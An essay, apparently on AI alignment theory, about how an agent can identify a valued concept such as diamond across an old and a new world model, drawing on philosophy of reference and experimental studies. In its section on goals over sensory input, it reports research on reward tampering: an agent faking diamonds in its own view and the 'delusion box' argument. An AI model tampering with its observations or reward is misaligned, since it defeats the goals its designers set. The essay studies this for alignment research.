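# Criteria for identifying the same concept across two world models

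## The problem of carrying a valued concept into a new world model

A world model is an agent's representation of what there is, how it changes and what the agent will observe. The agent can be a person, an animal or a computer program, so long as it makes predictions and acts on them. Each world model works with some stock of kinds, states and variables, and that stock is its ontology: atoms and bonds for a chemist, pieces and squares for a chess player. (Philosophers more often use "ontology" for the study of what exists. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, separates the two senses, and the one at issue here is the computer scientist's.)

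An agent's goals are defined using concepts from its world model, so it can aim to protect a forest only if its model includes forests. Decision theorists usually write a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every state the model allows, with higher numbers for better states. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each state. A valued concept is one used to define such a goal.

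When the agent replaces its ontology with a more accurate one, which is called an ontology shift, its utility function still assigns numbers to states that the agent no longer believes in. De Blanc (2011) named this problem an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, the goal has nothing to apply to. People can face a similar problem. *Ontological crisis*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Pärnpuu adds that such a person may keep the goal of helping the poor and justify it by common decency instead.

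To get out of the crisis, the agent needs a successor for the valued concept. A candidate is any pattern or variable in the new model that might count as the old concept. A translation map does the same job wholesale: it is a rule, possibly probabilistic, that takes states of the new model to states of the old one. With a map in hand the rest is arithmetic. If $\phi(t \mid s)$ is the probability that new state $s$ translates to old state $t$, the new utility function is

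$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(t).$$

If a new state maps to an old state worth 1 with probability 0.7, and otherwise to one worth 0, the new state is worth 0.7. The difficulty is choosing the map, because many maps exist and most are absurd. De Blanc proposed an algorithm that matches states by their behavior, though he called it ad hoc.

### The agent that wants diamonds

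The classic example is an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. *Ontology identification problem* describes it at length on Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky's former project for explaining problems in AI alignment. The goal looks precise, because the diamond in a region can be measured by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The example was chosen for that precision, because with love or justice a reader could blame every difficulty on the vagueness of the concept.

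Suppose the agent's programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. In the agent's model, every atom is a basic object with a type number, and carbon's number is 6. Each object has a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four type-6 objects. This works as long as the model consists of such objects.

The agent then receives evidence for nuclear physics, which describes an atom as a nucleus of protons and neutrons with electrons around it. The better model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no type-6 objects. A human chemist would easily conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons plus their electrons, and that the stone in the ring is what it always was. But nobody programmed the agent to take that step, and without it the agent behaves strangely.

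A technical tutorial on LessWrong describes two designs for an agent meant to maximise diamond. In the first, the agent can only entertain universes made of indivisible atoms. The simplest such universe it can find that fits the nuclear experiments probably contains an enormous computer that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. In the second design, the agent can entertain nuclear universes and comes to believe in one, but its utility function returns 0 because that universe contains no type-6 objects.

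The two designs behave alike, and a line of algebra shows why. Sort the agent's hypotheses into those with indivisible atoms, $A$, and those without, $N$. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a) = P(A)\,E[U \mid a, A] + P(N)\,E[U \mid a, N].$$

The utility on $N$ is 0 whatever the agent does, so the second term drops out of every comparison between actions. Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure that atoms have parts. One available action would turn an asteroid into ordinary diamond. Another would do nothing useful in any nuclear universe but, if the giant-computer story were true, would produce one atom's worth of diamond outside the computer. The first action scores 0 and the second scores one in a million, so the agent picks the second. It does so because its goal applies only to indivisible carbon, even though it is almost certain that no such carbon exists.

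The agent has made no factual mistake. It predicts its observations as well as any physicist, and it could identify every gem on Earth if someone had connected the word "gem" to anything in its current model. More evidence for nuclear physics will not help, because it only shrinks $P(A)$, and the agent continues to choose actions based on the probability that remains.

Writing the goal in current physics doesn't help much either. As Arbital points out, people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something may lie underneath them. The problem can also arise without new physics. A program that revises its internal encoding to save computing time can move its "carbon" to a place the old goal doesn't refer to. Arbital predicts that this will happen long before an agent discovers anything about matter. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*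 (Everitt et al., 2019) gives a small example. One model stores 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as the pair (0.9, 0.1), while another stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the pair directly will encourage opposite behaviour after a switch from one model to the other, even though neither the world nor the agent's beliefs about it have changed.

### Goals stated over sensory input

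An agent can avoid this problem if its goal is about the signals it receives, because its camera delivers the same kinds of signal whatever the agent comes to believe about matter. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of a learning agent, has such a goal. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI plans with a weighted mixture of all computable environments as its "world model" and tries to maximise the total reward it receives. The reward arrives through an input channel, so the goal stays the same when the agent's hypotheses change. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI by replacing reward with a utility function over whole histories of actions and percepts, where a percept is whatever the agent receives from its environment at one step. This allows many more goals, but they are still about histories of inputs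 and outputs, not about diamonds. The approach also depends on the agent keeping the same sensors and motors. De Blanc assumes a fixed set and leaves open what to do when someone replaces them.

An agent with such a goal, however, has a strong incentive to interfere with its own senses. Everitt and colleagues built a small grid world that shows this. The agent gets reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, and it sees only four tiles at a time. Each visit to a certain tile puts a fake diamond over one part of its view, so four visits cover the whole view. The agent then walks to the goal area and collects the maximum reward without having moved any real diamonds.

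Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reports a more general argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box", a device with which an agent can rewrite its own observations. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that such a box exists. Using the box is worth at least $p$, because a working box gives the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Not using it is worth at most $rp + (1-p)$, where $r < 1$ is the average reward the agent gets without altering its observations. The agent therefore prefers to use the box whenever $p > 1/(2-r)$. For $r = 0.5$ the threshold is two thirds, and the agent can explore until $p$ is as close to 1 as it likes.

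A goal over inputs can still avoid the tampering. Everitt and colleagues prove that if some fixed policy reliably accomplishes the task, then there is a reward over complete histories that avoids the tampering, since it can reward only histories in which the agent followed that policy. But whoever writes that reward must already know which histories lead to real diamonds, and might as well program the policy directly.

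Hibbard's remedy is to let the agent learn a model of its environment and then define utility on that model. For example, when his dogs are out of sight, he judges them reasonably happy because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. A delusion would spoil the model he relies on to look after them, so he has a motive to avoid it. But the designer does not know in advance what the learned model will contain, so the goal has to start out as a set of specifications to be matched to something in the model. Hibbard accepts that there may be no match. Anyone who wants an agent to care about the world rather than its camera input must therefore still decide what in a new model counts as the old concept.

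Preferences stated at a higher level may be easier to carry into a new world model. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) attaches value directly to events, which can be as coarse as "there is a diamond on the table", and does not require a complete list of basic physical states. A goal of that kind does not fail merely because the agent's fundamental physics has changed. Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the essay, agreed that the problem is real but found only a hint of a solution, because Demski does not specify the language of the events or how the agent revises their value as it learns. An agent that keeps the word "diamond" also still needs a rule for applying it in the new model.

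A sharper objection, from a commenter on the Arbital page, is that the diamond example creates its own difficulty, since nobody sensible would define "diamond" or "programmer" by hand in the agent's ontology. The commenter argues that whatever procedure first taught the agent the concept could teach it again under the new physics. That seems right as a criticism of hand-written definitions, but it doesn't remove the problem. A procedure that relearns "diamond" from the old labelled examples will settle on whichever new category fits the labels, and fitting the old labels is itself a standard for being the same concept. It may be a good standard, but there are competing ones.

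### Four criteria and three questions

Four standards of this kind compete.

- By the extension criterion, a candidate is the old concept if it applies to the same things as the old concept did in familiar cases (the extension of a concept is the set of things to which it applies).
- By the causal criterion, a candidate is the old concept if it has the same causal role, that is, if the same things typically produce it and it typically brings about the same things.
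- By the compression criterion, a candidate is the old concept if it captures the same real pattern, a real pattern being a regularity that makes it possible to describe data in fewer bits than it takes to list them.
- By the decision criterion, a candidate is the old concept if it has the same decision role, that is, if it makes the same difference to what the agent prefers and chooses.

In many models, the candidate will be a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the model infers to explain observations. Temperature is a latent variable for an agent that sees only the mercury in a thermometer.

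People who disagree about these criteria are often answering different questions. Some are saying what makes a candidate the same concept, while others are saying what counts as evidence that it is. A high thermometer reading, for example, is evidence of a fever but isn't the fever itself. Similarly, someone could hold that sameness consists in causal role and still check it by looking at familiar cases, because two concepts with the same causal role should usually pick out the same things. That view is compatible with recommending familiar cases as a test, but not with claiming that sameness is nothing more than agreement on familiar cases.

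Whether the candidate deserves the old concept's value is a separate question. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that when X turns out to be composed of Y, the agent should by default feel about Y as it felt about X, unless other considerations intervene. The entry calls this a normative principle. The diamond agent learns a fact about the world when it discovers that carbon atoms consist of smaller particles, but if it then treats only indivisible carbon as worth having, it is acting on a value judgement that nobody made. Arbital also concedes that consistency cannot settle the matter, since an agent that drops the old value and one that transfers it to the new thing can both be coherent. The argument for transferring the value is an appeal to people who have not yet made up their minds and would presumably rather not end up caring about nothing.

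It is plausible to assume by default that a value carries over with its concept, but there are exceptions. A collector who learns that diamonds and soot are made of the same element still has the concept of a diamond, but may like diamonds less. The former believer who still helps the poor has kept a value without the concept that used to support it. Of the four criteria, the decision criterion is the most likely to conflate identity with value, because an agent's preferences are already part of what it compares.

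### What a criterion has to deliver

A usable criterion must at least get familiar cases right, meaning those the old model classified with confidence. If the stone in a ring counted as diamond before the discovery of the nucleus, it should still count as diamond afterward. This requirement is weak, since many absurd candidate concepts also meet it, such as "diamond, or anything at all on the far side of the galaxy".

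Borderline cases are those that the old model classified inconsistently or with uncertainty. For example, when a bond in a crystal is stretched almost to breaking, a chemist who has only the atomic model may be unsure whether the two atoms are still bound. If a new model settles such a case, the criterion must determine whether the agent has learned something about its old concept or adopted a slightly different one.

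Novel cases are those that never came up under the old model or that it could not describe. For example, an ontology without neutrons cannot express the question of whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than the most common carbon isotope, is the right material for diamonds. These cases matter most in practice because an agent with a better model can do things that its old model could not represent, and it will tend to choose whichever of them score highest under its goal.

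Sometimes the old concept splits, meaning that two or more candidates each take over part of what it did. After the discovery of neutrons, "nuclei with six protons" and "nuclei with six protons and six neutrons" are both plausible candidates for what "carbon" meant. A criterion that ranks candidates may put one only slightly ahead, so it also needs a rule for whether the value should go to that candidate alone, to both, or be divided between them.

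Sometimes the new world model contains no good candidate for the old concept. Pärnpuu mentions the goal of locating one's sister when one has no sister. His harder case is a machine from an age that blamed disease on witches, with orders to get rid of them. It kills the people it takes for witches, and the level of disease does not fall. Pärnpuu finds it hard to imagine what could justify a move from "witches" to "bacteria and viruses". Yet a rule that always returns the closest match would have to match "witches" to something. It would pick out the people whom the neighbours had accused if it went by familiar cases, or microbes if it went by the causes of disease. A criterion has to be able to return the right answer, which is that there were never any witches.

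## Same extension on familiar cases

The extension criterion compares verdicts. Let $F$ be the set of familiar cases, and write $c(x)=1$ if the old concept applied to case $x$ and $c(x)=0$ if it didn't. A candidate in the new model gives its own verdict, $d(x)$, on each of those cases. The candidate is the old concept if

$$d(x) = c(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in F.$$

A looser version allows disagreement on a small fraction of $F$, because even a confident agent makes mistakes.

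This test is attractive because it requires only a way to show both models the same objects, so nobody has to look inside either model. For example, a jeweller who has never heard of a nucleus and a nuclear physicist could each pick out the diamonds from the same tray of stones. Their selections can be compared even though they may describe the stones in entirely different words. The agent that wants diamonds could run the same check on itself by listing the stones its old model counted as diamond, then searching its nuclear model for something that picks out those stones and excludes the glass ones.

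One difficulty arises even inside $F$, because old models can be confident and wrong. Many people once confidently classed whales as fish. If $c$ records what those people said, any successor to "fish" has to include whales, so modern zoology has dropped the concept rather than corrected a mistake. If $c$ instead records what "fish" really applied to, whales can be excluded, but then we can no longer read $c$ off the old verdicts, and we need a further standard to decide which verdicts were mistakes. The looser version of the criterion allows for scattered errors but not for a mistake about a whole class of animals, especially where whales make up many of the familiar cases.

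### Many extensions fit the same cases

The more serious trouble lies outside $F$. The objection has four premises.

1. An agent has classified finitely many cases, all from a limited range of circumstances.
2. Many different extensions agree with all of those verdicts.
3. These extensions disagree with each other about other cases, mostly novel ones.
4. The extension criterion takes account of nothing except verdicts on familiar cases.

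All of these extensions therefore pass the test. Since they differ from one another, they can't all be the old concept, so passing the test is not enough to make something the old concept.

The fourth premise restates the definition, and the second and third follow from counting. If there are $n$ novel cases and each could fall inside or outside the concept, then $2^n$ extensions agree with the verdicts on familiar cases. With twenty novel cases there are 1,048,576 such extensions, and sorting another thousand familiar stones doesn't lower that number.

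The philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue" is the best-known illustration. An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. A new model with "grue" in place of "green" would match the old one on every familiar emerald but differ from it on emeralds dug up after the date.

The first premise is the most open to challenge. A concept seems to be more than a record of past verdicts, because an agent is also disposed to classify things it hasn't met yet. A chemist shown a new stone, for example, will test it and give an answer. If $F$ included every case that the agent *would* classify with confidence, few rivals might remain.

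However, people's dispositions don't cover every case. In *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, Sud discusses an example from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. "Quadding" gives the same results as adding for numbers of moderate size, but always gives 5 for extremely large numbers. Nobody has any disposition to answer sums with numbers too long to say or write, so human dispositions fit quadding as well as they fit adding. A defender of the dispositional view can appeal to the answers of an idealised speaker, who is perfectly rational and can produce any sentence.

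Idealising doesn't obviously help with the islanders in Mark Wilson's "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), because they are disposed to classify the same new object in two different ways. They have never seen an aeroplane, and they will call it a bird if they first see one in the air but a house if they first find one on the ground. Their past sorting of gulls and huts is the same in both cases and favours neither outcome. They also need not feel, in either case, that they have changed the meaning of a word. If they hold birds sacred, whether they may strip the aeroplane for its metal depends on whether it was flying when they first saw it.

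Wilson's example is harder to answer than Goodman's. A reply to Goodman only needs some ground for ruling out absurd candidates such as grue. In Wilson's example, the islander's "bird" could include aeroplanes or exclude them, and neither candidate is absurd.

### Samples and their hidden nature

One reply is that familiar cases not only supply verdicts but are also samples of something whose nature the agent may not yet know. Putnam (1973) argued for this in *Meaning and Reference* with a story about Twin Earth, a planet like Earth, down to the language, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound with a long formula, abbreviated XYZ, instead of H₂O. At normal temperatures and pressures, XYZ is indistinguishable from water.

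In 1750, nobody on Earth or Twin Earth knew the chemistry of what they called "water". An English speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts about the liquid each called by that name, but Putnam holds that their words applied to different liquids. If the man on Earth had called a glass of XYZ water, he would have been mistaken, and chemists could have shown this some fifty years later. He was implicitly following roughly this rule: something is water if it is the same liquid as *this*, where "this" is a sample from his own surroundings. Putnam calls "same liquid as" a theoretical relation, meaning that finding out whether it holds between two samples can take any amount of research. The rule also assumes that the sample is the same liquid as most of what the community calls water. If the speaker has unknowingly pointed at a glass of gin, the definition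 no longer applies and some fallback condition is used instead.

After an ontology shift, the procedure takes the things the old model classed as diamonds, uses the new model to find the underlying structure they share, and counts anything with that structure as diamond. The structure is a lattice of nuclei with six protons each, plus their electrons. The procedure rules out grue because nothing in an emerald's make-up depends on when somebody examined it. It excludes whales from "fish" as long as most of the samples were fish. It also excludes the islanders' aeroplane from "bird", however it arrived, because it has none of the anatomy that gulls and parrots share.

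That is an improvement, but it is no longer the extension criterion. The verdict on a novel case now comes from the relation "same liquid as" or "same stuff as", and the familiar cases do not settle which relation that is. For example, each hydrogen atom in heavy water has an extra neutron, but the formula is still H₂O if one ignores the difference between isotopes. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte imagined a "Deuterium Earth" with an ocean of heavy water. He concluded that H₂O content is neither necessary nor sufficient to fix what "water" refers to, as Massimi (2012) recounts in *Dwatery ocean*, a paper critical of his account. *Water is not H2O* objects more generally to the assumption, on Putnam's side, that the kinds ordinary speakers recognise line up with the kinds of chemistry. Chemists who need to avoid ambiguity use a much finer set of terms, none of which matches the plain word "water".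 The earlier question about carbon-14 and diamonds raises the same problem. Ordinary diamonds are made of atoms with six protons, almost all of which also have six neutrons, so pointing to a diamond does not settle whether the relevant hidden nature includes the neutrons.

Some concepts have no hidden nature to find. Houses have no common microstructure, and neither do homes, heirlooms or safe neighbourhoods. Agents value many things of this sort.

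### Experiments on Twin Earth

Putnam's argument leans on a judgement that most philosophers share, namely that the Twin Earth liquid is not water. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, tested whether other people share it. They recruited 600 people online and gave each a story about gold, tigers or water. In one version the Twin Earth thing looked and behaved just like the familiar thing but had a different inner structure. In the other version it differed in appearance as well. Participants then picked the statement they most agreed with: that the thing was a member of the kind, that it was not, or that there was a sense in which it was and a deeper sense in which it was "not truly" one at all. The analysis covered the 391 people who answered both comprehension questions correctly. These are the results for the version with the same appearance:

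| Kind | A member in one sense, not in another | A member | Not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Only a quarter gave the philosophers' answer about water. When the thing also looked different, between 69% and 81% said outright that it was not a member of the kind. Tobia and colleagues take this as some evidence that people have two separate standards for membership in a natural kind, one based on surface properties and one based on deeper causal properties.

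However, the two-sense statement is easy to agree with. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a man of five foot eleven is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense, but nobody concludes that "tall" has two meanings. When 182 new participants rated the two halves of the statement separately on a scale from 1 to 7, the lookalikes averaged 4.73 and 4.39, not far above the midpoint of 4. Their evidence from context is more persuasive. Among 456 people, those who read about a town rule, such as one against filling home pools without approval, were more willing to count the lookalike as the real thing than those who read about supplies for a university science test. The same shift appeared among 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, who had to say whether fish with altered genes were salmon.

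Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, likewise argue that the meaning of a natural kind term shifts with the conversation. Their experiments used the catoblepas, a legendary beast with a scaly back and a deadly gaze, whose description came from encounters with wildebeest. Participants tended to agree that catoblepas are wildebeests and to deny that catoblepas exist. If the story is right, every familiar case of a catoblepas was a wildebeest, so a matcher that goes by familiar cases has to return wildebeests for "catoblepas", just as it has to return the accused neighbours for "witch".

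Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, reran the catoblepas story, hoping to vindicate Kripke and Putnam. They first asked 80 people what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas. Of the 53 usable answers, 30 treated the animals as real and 23 did not. They then asked other people whether a single statement was true. Of 38 people, 34 agreed that catoblepas were real animals that medieval writers had misdescribed. Of 40 others, 33 agreed that catoblepas had never really existed. When another 62 people judged both statements, 31 contradicted themselves, nearly always by accepting both. Devitt and Porter conclude that the experiments, including their own, are faulty because they rely on unfamiliar words or fantastical stories. They also give up on finding one theory of reference for all natural kind terms.

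Other evidence is mixed. Devitt and Porter cite a 2009 experiment by Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja in which only 17% of people chose the answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no" when it was offered. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) tested scenarios of this kind on 600 people using three types of question, and its results fit the view that underlying essence is the only standard. Defenders of that view have also suggested that participants in the earlier studies were reasoning diagnostically, treating a watery look as evidence of a watery essence. *Against Arguments From Diagnostic Reasoning* (2023) replies that this probably won't explain away the data.

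These results are too sensitive to wording to say with confidence what share of people side with Putnam. But the disagreement still bears on the criterion, because the surface standard and the essence standard agree on familiar cases. As Nichols and colleagues note, "There is water in the Hoover dam" is true on either standard. An agent could therefore hold both standards or only one, and its judgments about familiar cases would be the same.

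In *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) asked 48 Italian laypeople and 62 Italian chemists to judge sentences about various liquids. The two groups were equally likely to accept that a given liquid was "a type of water", but the chemists were more likely to accept that it was "only partly water", even for liquids that are called water. Someone who compared the groups only on the first judgment would conclude that they had the same concept.

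### Eligible properties

Another reply to the objection is that the candidates don't start out equal. Philosophers usually trace it to David Lewis. Some properties are more natural than others, in the sense that they mark real divisions in the world, and a more natural property is a more eligible meaning for a word. On the theory that Sud calls reference magnetism, the right interpretation of a language is the one that best combines eligibility with fit, where fit is agreement with the way speakers are disposed to use their sentences. Green and grue tie on fit, and green wins because it is more natural. Adding beats quadding for the same reason. (Lewis may not have held this theory himself. Sud cites an argument by Wolfgang Schwarz that he only floated it for people who accept certain assumptions of Putnam's.)

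Favoring natural kinds helps exclude absurd candidates. It can also justify dropping whales from "fish", since the resulting kind is much more natural and fits the familiar cases only slightly worse. It doesn't settle how much fit an agent should give up. Carbon is arguably a more natural kind than diamond, so an agent that gave naturalness too much weight would collect soot as if it were diamond.

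Eligibility also doesn't decide between sensible candidates. "Six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" both mark real divisions, and so do the two quantities in relativity that could each be identified with Newtonian mass. In Wilson's case, eligibility presumably favours a biological extension for "bird" that excludes aeroplanes. The islanders who called the aeroplane a "bird" when they saw it fly would then have been misapplying their own word, however long they went on using it that way. That may be right for "bird", but it is much less attractive for "house", where neither extension is particularly natural.

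An agent in the middle of an ontology shift also needs a way to measure naturalness. Goodman showed that the obvious measure, the length of a definition, depends on the vocabulary. Let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue", so that an object is bleen if it is blue and someone examines it before the date, or if it is green and nobody does. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", since an object is green if it is grue and someone examines it before the date, or if it is bleen and nobody does. Definitions that were short in the old ontology can therefore be long in the new one, and vice versa. If the agent measures eligibility by its own vocabulary, the standard changes along with what it is supposed to hold steady. Lewis's naturalness is a feature of the world and doesn't change with the agent's ontology, but an agent can access it only through some model.

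Sud's own results show that the position needs a further commitment. They start from an older argument associated with Putnam. If we swap objects around under any scheme and reinterpret every word to follow the swap, "dog" might now apply to the number 2, yet every whole sentence keeps its truth conditions, so the twisted interpretation fits as well as the intended one. Eligibility should exclude it, because the twisted "dog" is such an unnatural property. Sud argues that naturalness for predicates alone is not enough. On a weak assumption about what a language can express, it leaves the meaning of "there is" radically indeterminate, and on a slightly stronger assumption it leaves the predicates indeterminate too. To exclude twisted interpretations, a defender has to accept that logical words also have more and less natural meanings. Some philosophers readily accept that, but it extends the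 theory well beyond classifying objects such as stones on a tray.

### Learning a concept from a few labelled cases

An argument about what a computer program could learn also rests on underdetermination. The argument starts with a hypothetical method for automated ontology identification, which finds a human concept inside a predictive model that works in some unfamiliar way. The method takes the model and a limited set of easy cases that people can label without error. The question might be "Is the diamond in the vault?", with labels only for simple plans that a person can follow. The method is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no". It is also guaranteed to answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set, since otherwise it would be useless.

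Both guarantees sound modest, but together they are very powerful. Call the easy set $E_0$. The method says "yes" to some further cases $Y_1$, and by the first guarantee it is right about all of them. People can therefore add those cases to the labelled ones,

$$E_1 = E_0 \cup Y_1,$$

train a new predictive model, and run the method again to get $E_2$. If a suitable model is available at every round, the process has no stopping place short of a perfect judge, one that answers the question correctly in every case there is.

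But some of those cases require a choice. Suppose the organisers of a paragliding event sort pilots into licensed and unlicensed, and a very experienced pilot arrives from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could extend their distinction to this pilot in several sensible ways, and they pick one that suits their purposes. The old labels record only who had a licence. A method that reliably extended the concept as the organisers would want must have learned about their purposes from somewhere else, and it is hard to see where. The argument's conclusion is that no such method exists.

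This argument is not a proof, and it has several weaknesses. The process can keep covering new cases forever without making useful progress. For example, a program that classifies essays could, in each round, handle essays with one more blank space at the end, and never reach an essay that was hard to begin with. The argument also depends heavily on the guarantee that every round is correct. If each round were right with probability 0.99, and the errors were independent, a hundred rounds would all be right only about 37% of the time. Finally, repetition can't create information, so if the rounds do reach the right answers, the first labels and the method's assumptions together already implied them.

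A better objection is that a concept need not have a definite answer in every case. The method could label a diamond ground to dust "unclear", and an agent could keep to plans that leave the diamond unmistakably in the vault. This policy seems sensible, and it would work with a judge that is far from perfect. But the method would still have to identify the unclear cases, which can be as hard as classifying them.

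Underdetermination doesn't prevent people from learning concepts from a few examples. Children learn what a cat is from a handful of cats, and after a while others can see that they have learned it. They can do this because they don't rely on the labels alone. They start with senses and expectations much like those of the people who teach them, and they never consider "cat until next Tuesday" as a possible meaning. In effect, they have a ranking of candidates before they see the first cat, and they only need the labels to choose among the few at the top. Two world models might share such a ranking for principled reasons, and research on natural latents tries to establish this. If they do share one, agreement on familiar cases is good evidence of a shared concept, but only because of the ranking, which is not part of the extension criterion.

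Agreement on familiar cases is also weaker evidence when the new cases are stranger. If a surgical robot rebuilt a diamond as its own mirror image, down to the molecules, it would still be a diamond, and its owner would have no reason to mind. A dog rebuilt the same way would look healthy, with every organ in good order, but it would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. An owner who knew nothing about the handedness of molecules would confidently label the mirrored dog "healthy". To predict that it would starve, the owner would have to know how a dog's body turns food into energy, and a collection of healthy dogs sorted by eye doesn't include that information.

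## Same causal role

The owner of the mirrored dog may know how a healthy dog functions as well as how it looks. A healthy dog gets energy from its food, heals from cuts, and recovers from minor infections. The mirrored dog fails this check because it doesn't get energy from its food. The mirrored diamond still scratches glass and bends light just as the original did, so it passes the same sort of check. The causal criterion consists entirely of checks like these.

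To apply this criterion, an agent needs an exact way to describe the role a concept had. The standard method comes from David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), which deals with words that a scientific theory introduces.

Suppose the doctors of a nineteenth-century town explain cholera by something they call "the cholera poison". Their theory has three clauses:

1. Cholera patients pass the poison into the water supply.
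2. People who swallow a trace of the poison fall ill with cholera and then pass out more of it.
3. Boiling the water destroys the poison.

Lewis's first step is to join the clauses into one long sentence. The second is to strike out "the cholera poison" wherever it occurs and write $x$ instead, which leaves a description with a gap in it. The last step is to let the term name whatever fills the gap, provided that exactly one thing does. With $P$, $S$ and $B$ for the three clauses,

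$$\text{the cholera poison} = \text{the one } x \text{ such that } P(x) \wedge S(x) \wedge B(x).$$

In modern microbiology, the bacterium *Vibrio cholerae* fills the gap. If a theory introduces several terms at once, each gets its own variable, and Lewis looks for a set of things that together satisfy the theory. The terms can therefore help define one another without circularity.

All the other words keep the meanings they already had. Lewis calls them O-terms, though they need not describe observations. "Water", "boiling" and "cholera" are O-terms because the doctors understood them before they had the theory.

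Lewis argued that a statement like "the cholera poison is *Vibrio cholerae*" can follow from what scientists already accept. Most philosophers of science at the time thought it was an extra hypothesis, which scientists adopt because it makes their theories simpler. By definition, the poison is whatever alone fits the three clauses. If microbiology implies that the bacterium fits them and that nothing else does, it follows that the poison is the bacterium. An agent in the middle of an ontology shift would then need no separate rule for matching concepts. But the premise that nothing else fits them is demanding. In Lewis's own example, about hormones, the new biochemistry has to include facts such as that a certain gland secretes only one substance.

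The definition picks out the thing that does the job, but this could mean the thing that does it now or whatever does it in the situation under discussion. If *Vibrio cholerae* died out and an engineered virus spread the disease in exactly the same way, that future would contain the cholera poison only on the second reading. Lewis separates these two readings and prefers the second for phrases of the form "the property of having so-and-so". The difference matters for goals, because an agent trying to rid the world of cholera poison would ignore the virus on the first reading and fight it on the second.

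### Near-fits, no fit and several fits

Old theories are usually wrong somewhere, so nothing fits them exactly. Suppose the doctors also believed a fourth clause, that the poison is a lifeless substance that cannot multiply by itself. The bacterium does not satisfy that clause. Lewis lets the term name whatever comes nearest to fitting the theory, if it comes near enough. He suggests replacing the theory with a slightly weaker one that the near-fits satisfy exactly. Here the weaker theory could be that at least three of the four clauses are true.

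The bacterium passes this weaker test, but so does cholera toxin, the protein the bacterium uses to make people ill. Patients excrete it, boiling destroys it, and it isn't alive. It fails only the second clause, because a person who swallows pure toxin gets the diarrhoea but doesn't make more toxin. Each candidate therefore fails one clause of four. Most people would choose the bacterium, since the second clause explains how an epidemic spreads, but counting clauses gives that clause no extra weight. The count also depends on how the doctors divided their sentences. If they had written "it is lifeless" and "it cannot multiply by itself" as two clauses, the bacterium would fail two and the toxin would be the nearer fit. Judging nearness therefore requires a measure of which clauses matter, and Lewis doesn't supply one.

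Lewis uses phlogiston as an example of a term that nothing fits. Chemists before Lavoisier held that things release phlogiston when they burn. According to the oxygen theory, burning things instead take up oxygen from the air, and no substance comes close to doing what phlogiston was supposed to do. Lewis concludes that "phlogiston" names nothing.

Even so, much of the old theory survived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) explains that both theories treat combustion, respiration and the calcination of metals (turning them to powder by heating them in air) as one kind of process, with the smelting of ore as its reverse. Chemists could also reinterpret the phlogiston theorists' tables of which substances combine with which. So a sentence like "this log is full of phlogiston" has a usable translation, roughly "this log can take up a lot of oxygen", even though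 phlogiston does not exist. This translation preserves the goal of a household that wanted phlogiston-rich logs for the winter, but not that of a collector who wanted phlogiston for its own sake.

The threshold for "near enough" also determines whether "witch" refers to anything. Microbes fit the clause "witches cause disease", but they fail the theory's other clauses, according to which witches are people, bear grudges and cast spells. As long as fitting one clause isn't enough, "witch" refers to nothing under Lewis's method, which is the correct result.

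Some philosophers have in effect let one clause of a causal role settle what a word refers to. C. L. Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg argued that "ether", the nineteenth-century name for the medium that carries light, referred to whatever causes the phenomena that led people to introduce the word. On that view, "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along. Larry Laudan objected that this makes reference trivial, because something always causes the phenomena. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, by the same reasoning, Aristotle was referring to geodesic motion in curved spacetime when he wrote about the natural motion of objects. Laudan's objection seems right. A causal role must be fairly detailed before we can identify a word's referent as whatever fills it.

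A more detailed theory also helps when several things fit. The atomic chemists believed that a pure diamond contains only carbon. About one atom in ninety in a natural diamond has a seventh neutron, so "six protons and six neutrons" doesn't fit that belief, while "six protons" does. Familiar cases alone didn't decide between the two. But as Lewis points out, a stronger theory is less likely to fit several things and more likely to fit none. If the chemists also believed that atoms last forever, "six protons" fails too, because carbon-14 slowly decays into nitrogen.

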